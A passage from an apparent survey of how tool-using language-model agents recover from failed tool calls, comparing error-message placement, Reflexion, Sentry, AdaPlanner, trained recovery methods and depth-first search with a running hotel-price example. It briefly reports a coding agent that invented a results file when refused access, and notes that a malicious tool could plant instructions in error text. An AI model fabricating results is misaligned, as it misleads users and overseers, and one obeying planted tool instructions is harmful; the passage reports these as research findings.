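The same error can lead to different actions depending on where it appears in the conversation. Woo and colleagues tested this with 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used only errors with a clear right response (repeat the call, correct it or stop) and compared five ways of delivering each error.

| Delivery | Failed call and error | Added text |
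|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Guidance in the tool result | Kept | One sentence after the error |
| Note in the original request | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the user's request |
| Note in a new message, call removed | Removed | Same note and guidance in a new user message |
| Note in a new message, call kept | Kept | Same note and guidance in a new user message |

The note restates the call and its error, and the guidance tells the model how to respond correctly, for example by saying that the fault is temporary and a retry should work. The study therefore measures whether a model follows good advice, not whether it can diagnose a fault by itself.

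An initial experiment covered six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, plus two with 32 billion. It also tested the note without guidance. These are the percentages of correct next actions for three of the models, with 60 conversations behind each figure:

| Model and correct action | Unchanged | Guidance in tool result | Note only | Note and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, repeat the call | 0 | 8 | 100 | 100 |
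| Qwen3-8B, stop | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, repeat the call | 33 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, stop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, repeat the call | 98 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stop | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these models gave up when a retry would have worked, instead of looping endlessly. When the error was unchanged, five of the first six repeated the call after a temporary fault in at most 37% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B almost always called the tool again, even when it should have stopped.

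Stronger wording did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in none of 60 cases even when told not to call any tool again. It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed it. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B also rarely stopped unless the failed call stayed in the conversation. It stopped in 95% of cases with the unchanged error, in 2% with the note in the original request, and in 100% with the call kept and the note in a new message.

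On average, keeping the call and adding a new message raised correct actions by 3.9 points among the seven smaller models and 5.3 points among the six larger ones, compared with the note in the original request. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, both differences were close to zero.

#### Effects on whole tasks

Woo and colleagues then built this method into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine had to recognise errors from their text alone. On ToolMaze's simplest tasks, the method raised the pass rate after explicit errors by 14.2 points for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and by 10.5 points for two models with 32 and 70 billion. For the smaller models, most of the gain came from temporary faults, where the pass rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. The method produced no measurable gain on the tasks from Kraishan's study.

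The engine was poor at recognising the type of error. It gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, gave none for 66.3%, and mistook a permanent fault for a temporary one in the remaining 3.9%. When a program that knew the exact type of fault added the guidance to the tool result, agents improved by 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones. Information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the message appears.

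The new method most clearly improved honest reporting. The coding agent had sometimes invented results when it was refused access. With the method, it reported the problem in all 12 runs, across two models, and never invented a results file. Without the method, it reported the problem in seven of 12. When the service failed only temporarily, the method helped Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-8B.

The method also introduces a security risk because it copies the tool's error text into a user message, which models may give more authority than a tool result. A malicious tool could exploit this by putting instructions in its error text.

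For converter A, the guidance could make matters worse. The engine treats the words "Service Unavailable" as a sign of a temporary fault. If A's 503 error includes them, the engine returns a message that a retry should succeed, and it repeats this message after every failure because it checks only the latest results. An agent that follows the advice will keep calling A until it reaches its limit. To prevent this, the program would need to count A's failures and recommend a different converter after the first or second.

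## Starting again with a written lesson: Reflexion

With Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a short note on what went wrong, then attempts the whole task again with the note in its prompt. The model's weights don't change, so the note has to contain everything the agent learns from the failure.

### The three roles and the loop

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work into three roles:

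- The actor attempts the task. For tasks with tools, it is a ReAct agent.
- The evaluator scores the finished attempt. It can be a language model, a hand-written rule, a set of software tests, or a comparison with a known answer.
- The self-reflection model reads the attempt and its score and writes a lesson, which identifies the likely mistake and a better action.

The actor sees the stored lessons when it starts its next attempt. The memory usually holds only one to three of them, because a long prompt could exceed the model's limit. In pseudocode:

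```
memory = empty
for trial = 1 to budget:
    reset the task to its starting state
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    score = evaluator(trajectory)
    if score is a pass:
        return trajectory
    lesson = self_reflection(trajectory, score, memory)
    add lesson to memory
    if memory is over its limit:
        delete the oldest lesson
return failure
```

Writing the lesson is the hard part because the score may be only a pass or a fail, so the self-reflection model has to work out which of many actions caused the failure. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took the mug from a desk that also held the lamp, walked to another desk, and tried to use the lamp from there, which failed. Its lesson was to go to the first desk and find the lamp before the mug, and the second attempt needed three actions.

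Gumaan found small models copying failed calls. Reflexion may also reduce this copying, because the next attempt starts with a short description of the failure instead of the call itself.

### A success signal and a task that can restart

The loop depends on an evaluator that can recognise failure. For ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues used a simple rule that counts an attempt as failed if the agent gets the same response to the same action more than three times or takes more than 30 actions. In the hotel task, this rule would catch an agent that keeps calling converter A, but not one that calls converter C once and emails 187.50 euros.

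A language model might do better as the evaluator if it has the exchange rate. However, *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-criticism rarely contradicts a well-formed but wrong result, because the model that accepted the result also writes the criticism.

The agent must also be able to start the task again. This was easy in the original experiments, where a game could be reset and a question could be asked twice. The hotel task doesn't meet this requirement because it involves sending an email. Suppose the agent sends C's figure, the colleague complains, and the agent writes a lesson to avoid C. Even if the next attempt finds the right price, the colleague will have two emails with different prices.

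Restarting before the email is sent is harmless, although the agent has to repeat the hotel search and price lookup, and the price may have changed. A developer could therefore make restarting safe by holding the email as a draft until the evaluator accepts the attempt. A poor evaluator would still let an email with the wrong price go out.

### The original experiments

Shinn and colleagues tested the method on household games, factual questions and programming. In all three, the actor's tools worked normally.

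Reflexion tested GPT-3 on 134 ALFWorld games, using the same example trajectories that Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct. The comparison agent could also restart after a failure but wrote no lessons, so any advantage came from the lessons, not the extra attempts. Over 12 trials, the agent with lessons completed 130 games. The agent without them stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished about 22 percentage points behind. Lessons were especially useful when the agent wrongly believed it was holding an object, an error that could spoil a long series of later actions.

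The other results, as percentages of tasks solved, were:

| Task set | Model | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | text-davinci-003 | 30 | 55 |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26 | 38 |
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | GPT-4 | 39 | 51 |
| HumanEval, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 91.0 |
| HumanEval, 50 hardest problems in Rust | GPT-4 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
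| MBPP, Python | GPT-4 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| MBPP, Rust | GPT-4 | 70.9 | 75.4 |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems | GPT-4 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

#### Questions

In the HotpotQA tests, the evaluator checked whether each answer exactly matched the correct one and gave the agent the result. Agents that tried again without a lesson solved none of the questions they had first failed. Still, the gains probably overstate what Reflexion would do for a real user, who doesn't have the correct answer. Some of the gains may also come from rewording correct answers, since Yao and colleagues had found that many ReAct answers marked wrong were correct but phrased differently.

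In a separate test, Shinn and colleagues gave the agent the relevant text, so it needed no search tool. After a failed attempt, showing the agent a written reflection along with the record of that attempt raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing it the record alone.

#### Programming

For programming tasks, the agent wrote up to six tests of its own and treated a solution that passed them as finished. This worked well on HumanEval, where only 1.4% of the Python solutions that passed were wrong. On MBPP, 16.3% were wrong, which explains why Reflexion did worse there than a single attempt. The agent stops when a wrong solution passes its tests, just as it would stop after getting a plausible figure from converter C.

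On the 50 Rust problems, Reflexion helped only when the agent had both tests and written lessons. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems in one attempt. When it wrote lessons but had no tests, its score fell to 52%, because it couldn't tell when its code was right and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no lessons, its score stayed at 60%. Reflexion also required a capable model. StarChat-beta, a much weaker one, solved 26% of HumanEval with or without it.

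These results transfer poorly to unreliable tools. As Shinn and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to specify the correct output of a function that calls an API, so the agent has less to test against.

#### WebShop

Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on 100 shopping requests in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's description. They stopped after four trials because it had not improved significantly on ReAct, and the lessons were not helpful.

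The Reflexion paper concludes that the method can't solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration. In ALFWorld, the agent can see which actions are available, and in Wikipedia searches, imprecise queries can still work. But a shop's search engine often handles ambiguous wording badly, so the agent may need to try very different queries, and it can't tell from a note about the last query which new one will work.

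### What a lesson can add when a service is down

A broken tool creates a similar problem. The agent's failed attempt contains A's error messages but no information about B, so the self-reflection model can write "avoid converter A" but has no evidence that B works. This lesson stops the agent from trying A again, but the agent is still as likely to choose C as B. If A were the only converter on the agent's list, the lesson would give the agent a reason to stop but wouldn't help it finish the task.

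A ReAct agent can draw the same conclusion from A's error without restarting. Restarting helps more when an earlier choice caused the failure. For example, the agent may have chosen a hotel whose price no tool can look up, when it could have finished with a different hotel. Restarting also helps if the first attempt happened to find a working substitute, because the lesson can then include it.

A lesson can do harm if the fault is temporary. The lesson "Avoid converter A" may stay in memory after A recovers, and the agent would then avoid a working tool.

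An agent may also fail to follow a correct lesson. In *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) used PaLM 2 to operate simple web pages. They found that an agent given a plain written lesson could repeat the same mistake, fail to get back to the step where the lesson applied, or alternate between actions that had already failed.

They addressed this by enforcing the lesson in code. On the next attempt, the program repeats the actions before the mistake, makes the agent take the suggested action at the step where the mistake happened, and disables clicks that have already failed there. For actions other than clicks, they tried telling the model what not to do, but saw no benefit. In the hotel task, the equivalent would be to remove A from the tool list instead of asking the agent to avoid it.

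### Reflecting without restarting

Several later studies use the name Reflexion for a method that never restarts the task. One is Liu and colleagues' comparison on ToolBench, in which their adapted version scored between ReAct and DFSDT on average. It behaves quite differently from the original:

| | Restarting the task | Reflecting at the failed step |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent reflects | After the whole attempt fails | After an error or a problem in recent steps |
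| Earlier results | Discarded and obtained again | Kept |
| Signal it needs | A judgement of the whole attempt | An error message or a check during the run |
| Effect of an email already sent | The next attempt may send another | The agent can still see that it sent one |
| Main weakness | Repeats work and side effects | May keep building on an early mistake |

Reflection at a step works best when the error message makes clear what is wrong. *ReGRPO* (2026), which describes a training method for tool-using agents, gives an example in which an agent asks an image generator for a chart of past temperatures. The error message shows that the tool can't access historical records, so the agent writes down the type of error, the evidence and a plan, then switches to a search tool. A 503 error from converter A gives the agent much less information about the cause.

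*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared ReAct and Reflexion on simulated scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks with injected faults, including timeouts, rate limits and incomplete data. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%). Reflexion also made 1.8 extra tool calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct. Gupta suggests that ReAct's simpler way of retrying helped it, which is plausible for transient faults. But with only about 50 faults per method, the difference in recovery rates could be due to chance.

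#### The smart-home study

*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) adds reflection to a ReAct agent that controls household devices. After every action, an evaluator checks for confused reasoning and repeated errors. If it finds either, the agent writes a revised plan and continues in the same run, keeping up to three such plans in memory.

The evaluation tested six models on 25 scenarios, such as power cuts, cloud outages and conflicting sensor readings. The scores below are F1 percentages, which penalise both missing and unnecessary commands.

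| Model | Single answer | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.2 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.8 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| Grok 4.1 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.2 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.2 | 37.6 | 33.2 |

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez recommend agents for responding to failures, but these figures give little support for reflection. Reflection beat ReAct with only two of the six models, in one case by 0.3 points, and most scores have a margin of error of 7 to 10 points. The scenarios also concern failures in the home, which differ somewhat from tool calls that fail during a task.

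The published pseudocode may also have a flaw. It multiplies a running score by each new evaluation, which is either 0 or 1. After one failure, the score stays at zero, so the agent would reflect after every later action, even successful ones.

### Showing a lesson only when it applies: Sentry

A lesson about a failed tool is a distraction when the tool is working. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, therefore keep lessons outside the agent's context until a matching failure occurs. Their system trains no model. It runs alongside the agent and does the following:

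1. If an action is invalid, it asks the agent for a corrected one.
2. Otherwise, it checks the last five steps for loops, stalled progress or reasoning that the results don't support.
3. If it finds a problem, it retrieves up to five lessons about similar failures and uses them to guide the next step.
4. It reviews the following ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

Ji and colleagues built each method's memory on 50 tasks and tested it on 50 others, so Reflexion carried lessons from one task to another instead of restarting the same task. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B. Mind2Web Replay consists of recorded web tasks in which an agent can try again after a wrong action.

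| Method | WebShop, average reward | Mind2Web Replay, share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Reflexion | 0.295 | 0.531 |
| Sentry | 0.495 | 0.729 |

Sentry does more than store lessons, so this table can't show whether hiding them matters. Ji and colleagues tested that separately by giving two versions of Sentry the same fixed set of lessons. In one version, they also kept the full set permanently in the agent's context, which lowered the WebShop reward from 0.364 to 0.296 and Mind2Web completion from 0.651 to 0.599.

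They also continued the agent's run from each of 200 points where Sentry had found a problem in its behaviour, once with Sentry's guidance and once without. The agent recovered in 60.5% of the guided runs and 33.5% of the unguided runs. Sentry's own model judged these recoveries, but the final scores also favoured guidance, which improved the result in 74 pairs, made no difference in 101, and made it worse in 25.

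Across four benchmarks, Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. It mostly checks for the agent's own mistakes, so its benefit when a service is down is less certain. Still, Sentry's design suggests that "avoid converter A" would be better stored as a lesson that the agent sees only after A returns an error.

### Training recovery into the model

The alternative is to train the model on failures so that it doesn't need a written lesson. Three recent methods do this, using different kinds of practice.

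#### PALADIN

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, added faults to ToolBench trajectories and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each. They fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 of the resulting examples. When an error occurs during use, their system also finds the most similar of about 55 known failures and applies the response recorded for it, such as retrying, switching tools or stopping.

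Gemma-3-12B recovered from 23.8% of failures without this training, 61.4% with the method minus its matching step, and 89.7% with the full method, so the matching step and the rest of the training both contributed. A version trained on ToolBench's successful trajectories reached only 32.8%, which supports Zhu and colleagues' view that recovery may need its own training.

The 89.7% figure is probably too high. GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the results, so a model could score higher by imitating GPT-5's preferred responses. The improvement in task success is also unclear, because Gemma's final rate is 78.4% in the paper's main table and 87.4% in its text.

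#### Fission-GRPO

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed tool call lowers the model's reward, but the model gets little practice at what to do next. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns each failure into a new exercise. The method adds an error message to the failed attempt, has the current model continue from there several times, and rewards the better continuations. Most of the error messages come from a second model trained to imitate real ones.

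On multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 42.75% with the standard method, GRPO, to 46.75%. The rate of recovery after an error rose by 5.7 points. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, since GRPO reached only 41.75% with the same number of updates.

Accuracy was 44.00% when every failure produced the same generic message, so most of the improvement depended on specific feedback. If the agent used a wrong parameter, for example, the error message can identify the value to correct. The method may help less with an outage, where the error doesn't identify anything the agent can correct.

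#### Agent-Reflex

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically for unreliable tools, in three stages:

1. They built 557 simulated environments and injected faults based on 24,510 real error responses. By comparing successful and failed attempts from nine models, they extracted 1,170 rules for recovery.
2. They used these rules to generate successful recoveries, removed the rules from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the results.
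3. They continued with reinforcement learning in which some attempts had faulty tools. The model also received credit for choices that became more likely when the relevant rules were in its prompt.

They then tested it on customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, with and without tool faults. The figures are success rates.

| Agent | Without faults | With tool faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 14.1% |
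| Qwen3-8B with Reflexion | 34.5% | 17.2% |
| Agent-Reflex | 62.1% | 38.4% |

Reflexion added only 3.1 points under tool faults, while Agent-Reflex added 24.3. But much of Agent-Reflex's gain comes from being a better agent in general. It kept 62% of its fault-free score when tools failed, compared with 54% for the original model and 50% for Reflexion.

In some training examples, the model recovered by continuing from the first wrong step, and in others it started the whole task again. Removing the examples that continued lowered the average score on τ²-Bench under tool and user disturbances from 45.9% to 41.3%, and removing the ones that restarted lowered it to 42.4%. Restarting was safe in these examples because the simulator could restore its database to the starting state.

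## Revising a written plan: AdaPlanner

An AdaPlanner agent writes a plan for the whole task before its first tool call and revises it when a result doesn't fit the plan. In *AdaPlanner* (2023), Sun, Zhuang and colleagues argued that methods such as ReAct and Reflexion adjust only the next action, so an agent can make choices that look sensible at each step and still fail the task.

### How the plan works

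The plan is a short Python program. The model gets the task, a list of allowed actions and usually an example, and it writes a function with numbered steps. Each step ends with an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. Before the program runs, a second model call corrects any syntax errors. The plan can then change the agent's behaviour in two ways:

- **In-plan refinement** happens while results match the plan. Results often arrive as sentences, which are awkward for a program to use, so the plan calls a function named ask_LLM() to extract a value. In ALFWorld, for example, the game may list a knife, a lettuce and a saltshaker on a countertop. The model picks out the lettuce's number, and later steps use it. The plan itself stays the same.
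- **Out-of-plan refinement** happens when an assertion fails. The program stops with an error message that names the step and describes the current state. In ALFWorld, this covers the agent's location, the object it is holding and its last three interactions with the game. The model then writes a new plan.

The agent can resume the task partway through instead of starting again. Another model call compares the old and new programs and sets start_from, the number of the step where the agent resumes. The program also keeps the values it has already collected. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the agent tried to clean a lettuce without going to a sink. The new plan added the trip to the sink, and the agent continued from the third step.

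### The hotel task with AdaPlanner

A plan for the hotel task could look like this, where is_number() checks that a piece of text is a number:

```
def solution(agent, start_from=1):
    # General plan: find a hotel, look up its price,
    # convert the price to euros, email the result.
    if start_from <= 1:
        reply = agent.hotel_search("Tokyo")
        hotel = ask_LLM(f"Hotel name only, or 'none': {reply}")
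        assert hotel != "none", f"Error in step 1. {agent.report()}"
    if start_from <= 2:
        reply = agent.price_lookup(hotel)
        yen = ask_LLM(f"Price in yen only, or 'none': {reply}")
        assert is_number(yen), f"Error in step 2. {agent.report()}"
    if start_from <= 3:
        reply = agent.converter_a(yen, "JPY", "EUR")
        euros = ask_LLM(f"Amount in euros only, or 'none': {reply}")
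        assert is_number(euros), f"Error in step 3. {agent.report()}"
    if start_from <= 4:
        reply = agent.send_email(f"{hotel}: {euros} euros a night")
        assert "sent" in reply, f"Error in step 4. {agent.report()}"
```

Converter A returns its 503 error, ask_LLM() finds no amount in euros, and the assertion in step 3 fails. The model reads the error message and writes a new plan, in which one line is different:

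```
        reply = agent.converter_b(yen, "JPY", "EUR")
```

With start_from set to 3, the agent calls converter B and sends the email without repeating the hotel search or the price lookup. It makes five tool calls in total, the same number as a ReAct agent that switches to B immediately. But AdaPlanner has no rule for telling a transient fault from a permanent one, so the new plan could call A again.

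Resuming is also risky at step 4. If the email goes out but the tool's reply gets lost, the assertion fails, and an agent that resumes there sends a second email.

#### Converter C passes the check

Suppose the new plan uses converter C instead. C returns 187.50 euros, which is a number, so the assertion passes and the agent emails the wrong price. AdaPlanner detects only the faults that its assertions test for. A plan can fail undetected even when every call returns correct data. As *One Readout, Many Repairs* (2026) points out, tool calls can run without errors and still leave the user's request unfulfilled.

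A stricter assertion would catch C:

```
        assert 150 < float(yen) / float(euros) < 170
```

C's figure implies a rate of 128 yen to the euro, which fails the assertion, and B's implies 160, which passes. However, the model needs an approximate rate when it writes the plan. If that rate is out of date, B's correct figure will fail too. The plan could instead call both converters and assert that their results agree, which doesn't require a known rate.

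### The original experiments

Sun and colleagues tested AdaPlanner on ALFWorld and on MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated web pages where an agent clicks and types to complete a task.

#### ALFWorld

The ALFWorld test used the usual 134 games, with one example solution for each of the six types of chore and a limit of 50 actions. These are the percentages of games completed:

| Method | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
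|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 61.94 | 47.76 |
| Reflexion | 88.06 | 52.99 |
| AdaPlanner | 91.79 | 80.60 |

AdaPlanner's lead over Reflexion is much more convincing with GPT-3.5 Turbo than with GPT-3, where it is only five games. In the GPT-3 comparison, Reflexion also used a GPT-3.5 model to write its lessons. Shinn and colleagues had reported that Reflexion completed 130 games over 12 trials, seven more than AdaPlanner's 123. With GPT-3, AdaPlanner completed only 47% of the games that required finding two objects, while Reflexion completed 94%.

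Success rose with each further plan revision, even when the agent had only two example solutions to cover all six types of chore. According to the paper, AdaPlanner needed half as many examples as ReAct and Reflexion, but the appendix lists six each for AdaPlanner and ReAct and eight for Reflexion.

#### MiniWoB++

In nine of the 53 MiniWoB++ tasks, the page gives the agent feedback by changing after certain actions. The table shows success rates in percent. CC-Net is a model trained on demonstrations, and RCI is a prompting method in which the model writes a plan but corrects only the current action when something fails.

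| Method | Examples | 9 tasks with feedback | 44 tasks without | All 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Net | Over 23,000 per task | 87.00 | 95.66 | 94.00 |
| RCI | 93 in total | 81.56 | 92.68 | 91.00 |
| AdaPlanner | 59 in total | 91.11 | 93.22 | 92.87 |

RCI and AdaPlanner used the same model. AdaPlanner scored 9.6 points higher than RCI on the tasks with feedback but only 0.5 points higher on the others, as one would expect if its advantage came from revising the plan.

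#### Code and stored skills

AdaPlanner succeeded much more often when its plans were written as code. When Sun and colleagues translated the examples into ordinary language, success fell from 81% to 46% on ALFWorld and from 93% to 66% on MiniWoB++. They attribute the drop to hallucination, since code leaves the model less room to invent things. Code also lets the plan loop through possible locations and run exact checks, which may explain part of the difference.

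AdaPlanner can also store successful plans, called skills, and use them as examples for similar tasks. A plan revised during one task may contain details that apply only to that task, so the system keeps a skill only if adding it to the prompt raises the success rate. Of the 59 MiniWoB++ examples, people wrote 38 and AdaPlanner found the other 21.

Sun and colleagues measured the benefit of skills by giving the agent one example of the simplest type of ALFWorld task and testing it on the other five types. Skills nearly doubled its success rate. On MiniWoB++, where the agent started with no examples, skills raised its success rate by about 15%.

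#### How much the examples gave away

Some of the human-written examples include the fix for an error as well as the check that detects it. In a login task where pop-ups can appear, the error message includes an instruction to add code that closes the pop-up. In a number-guessing task, the error message lists the numbers that are still possible. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023), which proposes a competing method, likewise attributes AdaPlanner's early lead on ALFWorld to handcrafted programs that are hard to write without knowing the task.

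A developer who expects converter A to fail could write a similar message, such as "use another converter", but can't do this for a fault they haven't thought of. Neither test included a broken tool. The agents had to deal with objects in unexpected places and pages that changed, so the scores measure how well AdaPlanner corrects a wrong assumption, not how well it copes with an outage.

#### AdaPlanner with a recent model

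AdaPlanner's advantage over ReAct may have disappeared with newer models. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, ran both methods on the same 134 ALFWorld games with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. ReAct completed 91.79%, the same as AdaPlanner's best result from 2023, and AdaPlanner completed fewer. However, they had to adapt AdaPlanner's prompts to a modern model, so it may not have performed at its best.

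Their own method matched ReAct's score with 41% fewer tokens, weighted by price. The model plans up to five actions at once and predicts the result of each in a short sentence. If a result doesn't match its prediction, the program discards the remaining actions and asks for new ones. This removes the need to write assertions, but it wouldn't catch converter C. The method makes no predictions for actions that look up information, because their results are hard to predict, and a currency conversion is arguably such a lookup.

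### What a rewrite can break

Rewriting the whole plan to fix one step puts the other steps at risk. In AdaPlanner's formal description, the model writes each new plan P_t with the previous one in view:

ρ(P_t | g, c_t, P_{t−1})

Here g is the task and c_t is the context, as in ReAct. In the ALFWorld experiments, however, Sun and colleagues left the previous plan out of the prompt because GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 accepted only a limited amount of text. The model had to reconstruct the working steps from the task, an example and the error message. In the hotel task, it might name a variable "price" where the old plan had "yen", and the resumed program would then refer to a value that doesn't exist.

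Context limits are much larger now, but rewriting still tends to change more than it needs to. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, cites a test of travel-planning agents in which replanning changed six to nine parts of an itinerary and repair changed one or two. One remedy is to rewrite only the part that failed, as *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) does. Another is to let the model decide how much to keep. With the replanning prompt in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the model judges whether the old plan is salvageable and chooses between starting over and continuing from the last successful action.

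A good rewrite also needs informative feedback. *ToolChain* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with the AdaPlanner paper, found that AdaPlanner scored lower on tool-use tasks than its new search method. It attributes this to AdaPlanner's heavy reliance on feedback from the environment, which tools may not provide. A 503 error at least identifies the step that failed. An empty reply might mean that the tool is broken, the parameters are wrong or there is nothing to find, and each calls for a different plan.

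### Drawing a task graph first

Some newer systems plan everything in advance and never revise. In *Beyond ReAct* (2025; AAAI 2026), Wei, Dong and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models to turn a request into a graph of tools, with arrows showing which tools need another's output. Tools with no arrows between them can run at the same time. GPT-4o then carries out the plan.

Wei and colleagues measured plan quality and whole-task success. They assessed plan quality by counting how often a planner's graph exactly matched the reference plan. The graphs from their 8-billion-parameter planner matched in 80.3% of easy cases and 31.9% of hard ones, compared with 63.5% and 9.8% for GPT-4o. Their planner had an advantage because they had trained it on tasks from the same collection.

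On StableToolBench, which tests whole tasks, the planner with GPT-4o passed 59.8% of the solvable tasks on average, compared with 48.2% for GPT-4 with ReAct and 70.3% for GPT-4 with depth-first search. It also took the fewest inference steps, averaging 2.29. GPT-4o is a newer model than GPT-4, so the lead over ReAct may not come entirely from planning.

This test provides little evidence about how the system handles broken tools, because StableToolBench uses stored and simulated responses to avoid outages. The system would probably handle them badly because, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge, it has only one chance to produce a correct plan. They attribute a rival system's higher scores largely to its ability to correct errors along the way. In the hotel task, a graph that includes converter A would fail at that node. The graph would still be useful to a system that could revise it, because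 it shows that only the email depends on the conversion.

### Plans that meet hidden constraints

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested revision directly, with 307 household tasks such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Each task has two kinds of hidden constraints. World constraints limit what is available (there is no iron at home), and user constraints express preferences (the user worries about tools that get very hot). The agent learns of a constraint only when it proposes a plan that violates that constraint, and must then revise the plan. In the main test, each task had about 20 constraints of each kind.

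An agent succeeded only if its final plan violated no constraints and a panel of language models judged the plan feasible, physically plausible, effective and safe. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the ten models, at 67.75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.53% and Qwen3-32B 17.92%.

Forgetting the constraints was only part of the problem. Listing every known constraint in the prompt at each turn increased the number of plans that satisfied the constraints, but it raised accuracy by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested.

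In another experiment, they told agents which quality standards their plans had failed. Accuracy improved by around 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open-weight ones. The agents fixed the fault they had been told about but broke something that had been right. This is good evidence that revising a plan can undo earlier work, although these agents wrote their plans in ordinary language and had no assertions to protect the parts that worked.

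A missing iron is like an explicit, permanent fault because the agent learns exactly what is unavailable and has to find a substitute. But AdaPlanBench has no real tool calls, so the agents never saw a timeout, an ambiguous error or a wrong result, and they could revise a plan before any of it took effect.

### A planning test with broken tools

One recent planning benchmark does include broken tools. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, took 300 partly completed tasks, replaced an important tool's result with an erroneous one, and added a substitute tool to the list. They then classified the model's next action. These are the results for five of the 12 models, in percent:

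| Model | Switched to the substitute | Used some other tool | Retried the same tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 |

The better models usually found the substitute, but they were choosing one step at a time, not rewriting a whole plan. Another part of the benchmark suggests that whole plans are more fragile. Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered GPT-5's share of correct whole plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, but its share of correct next steps only from 85.3% to 78.7%. An agent that rewrites its plan after a failure has to commit to several choices at once from the same crowded list.

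The broken-tool test ends with the model's next action and nobody runs the substitute, so its figures aren't recovery rates. The benchmark also treats switching as the best response in every case, so a model gets no credit for a sensible retry.

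## Going back and trying another call: depth-first search

With depth-first search, an agent that gives up on a line of work returns to an earlier point in its trajectory and makes a different call from there. Qin and colleagues developed a version called DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree) so that ChatGPT could solve many ToolBench tasks and they could train a smaller model on the solutions. With ReAct, even GPT-4 often failed to find a solution, because a single bad call could trap the model in a loop and each attempt explored only one path. They eventually collected 126,486 solved tasks using DFSDT.

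### How DFSDT works

The search builds a tree. Each node is a point in a trajectory, and each branch from it is a different next call. Besides the ordinary tools, the agent has two special functions: "Finish with Final Answer", which ends the search, and "Finish by Giving Up", which abandons the current node. In simplified pseudocode:

```
search(trajectory):
    tried = empty list
    while budget remains:
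        call = model(task, trajectory, tried)
        if call is "Finish with Final Answer":
            return the answer
        if call is "Finish by Giving Up":
            return nothing
        add call to tried
        result = run(call)
        answer = search(trajectory + call + result)
        if there is an answer:
            return the answer
    return nothing
```

At a new node, the list of tried calls is empty and the agent takes an ordinary ReAct step. If the agent never gives up, the search follows one path from start to finish, so DFSDT behaves like ReAct and uses the same amount of compute.

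When the agent gives up, the program returns to the previous node and drops the abandoned branch from the conversation. It then lists the calls the agent has already made from that node, tells the agent that all previous attempts failed, and asks for a different call. If the agent can't find one worth making, it can give up again, and the search goes back another node. The search stops at the first final answer.

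DFSDT deletes the failed branch but keeps a record of the call that started it. Gumaan's findings on small models suggest that this is safer than deleting everything, but that a weak model may still copy the recorded call.

### Why depth-first, and why without ranking

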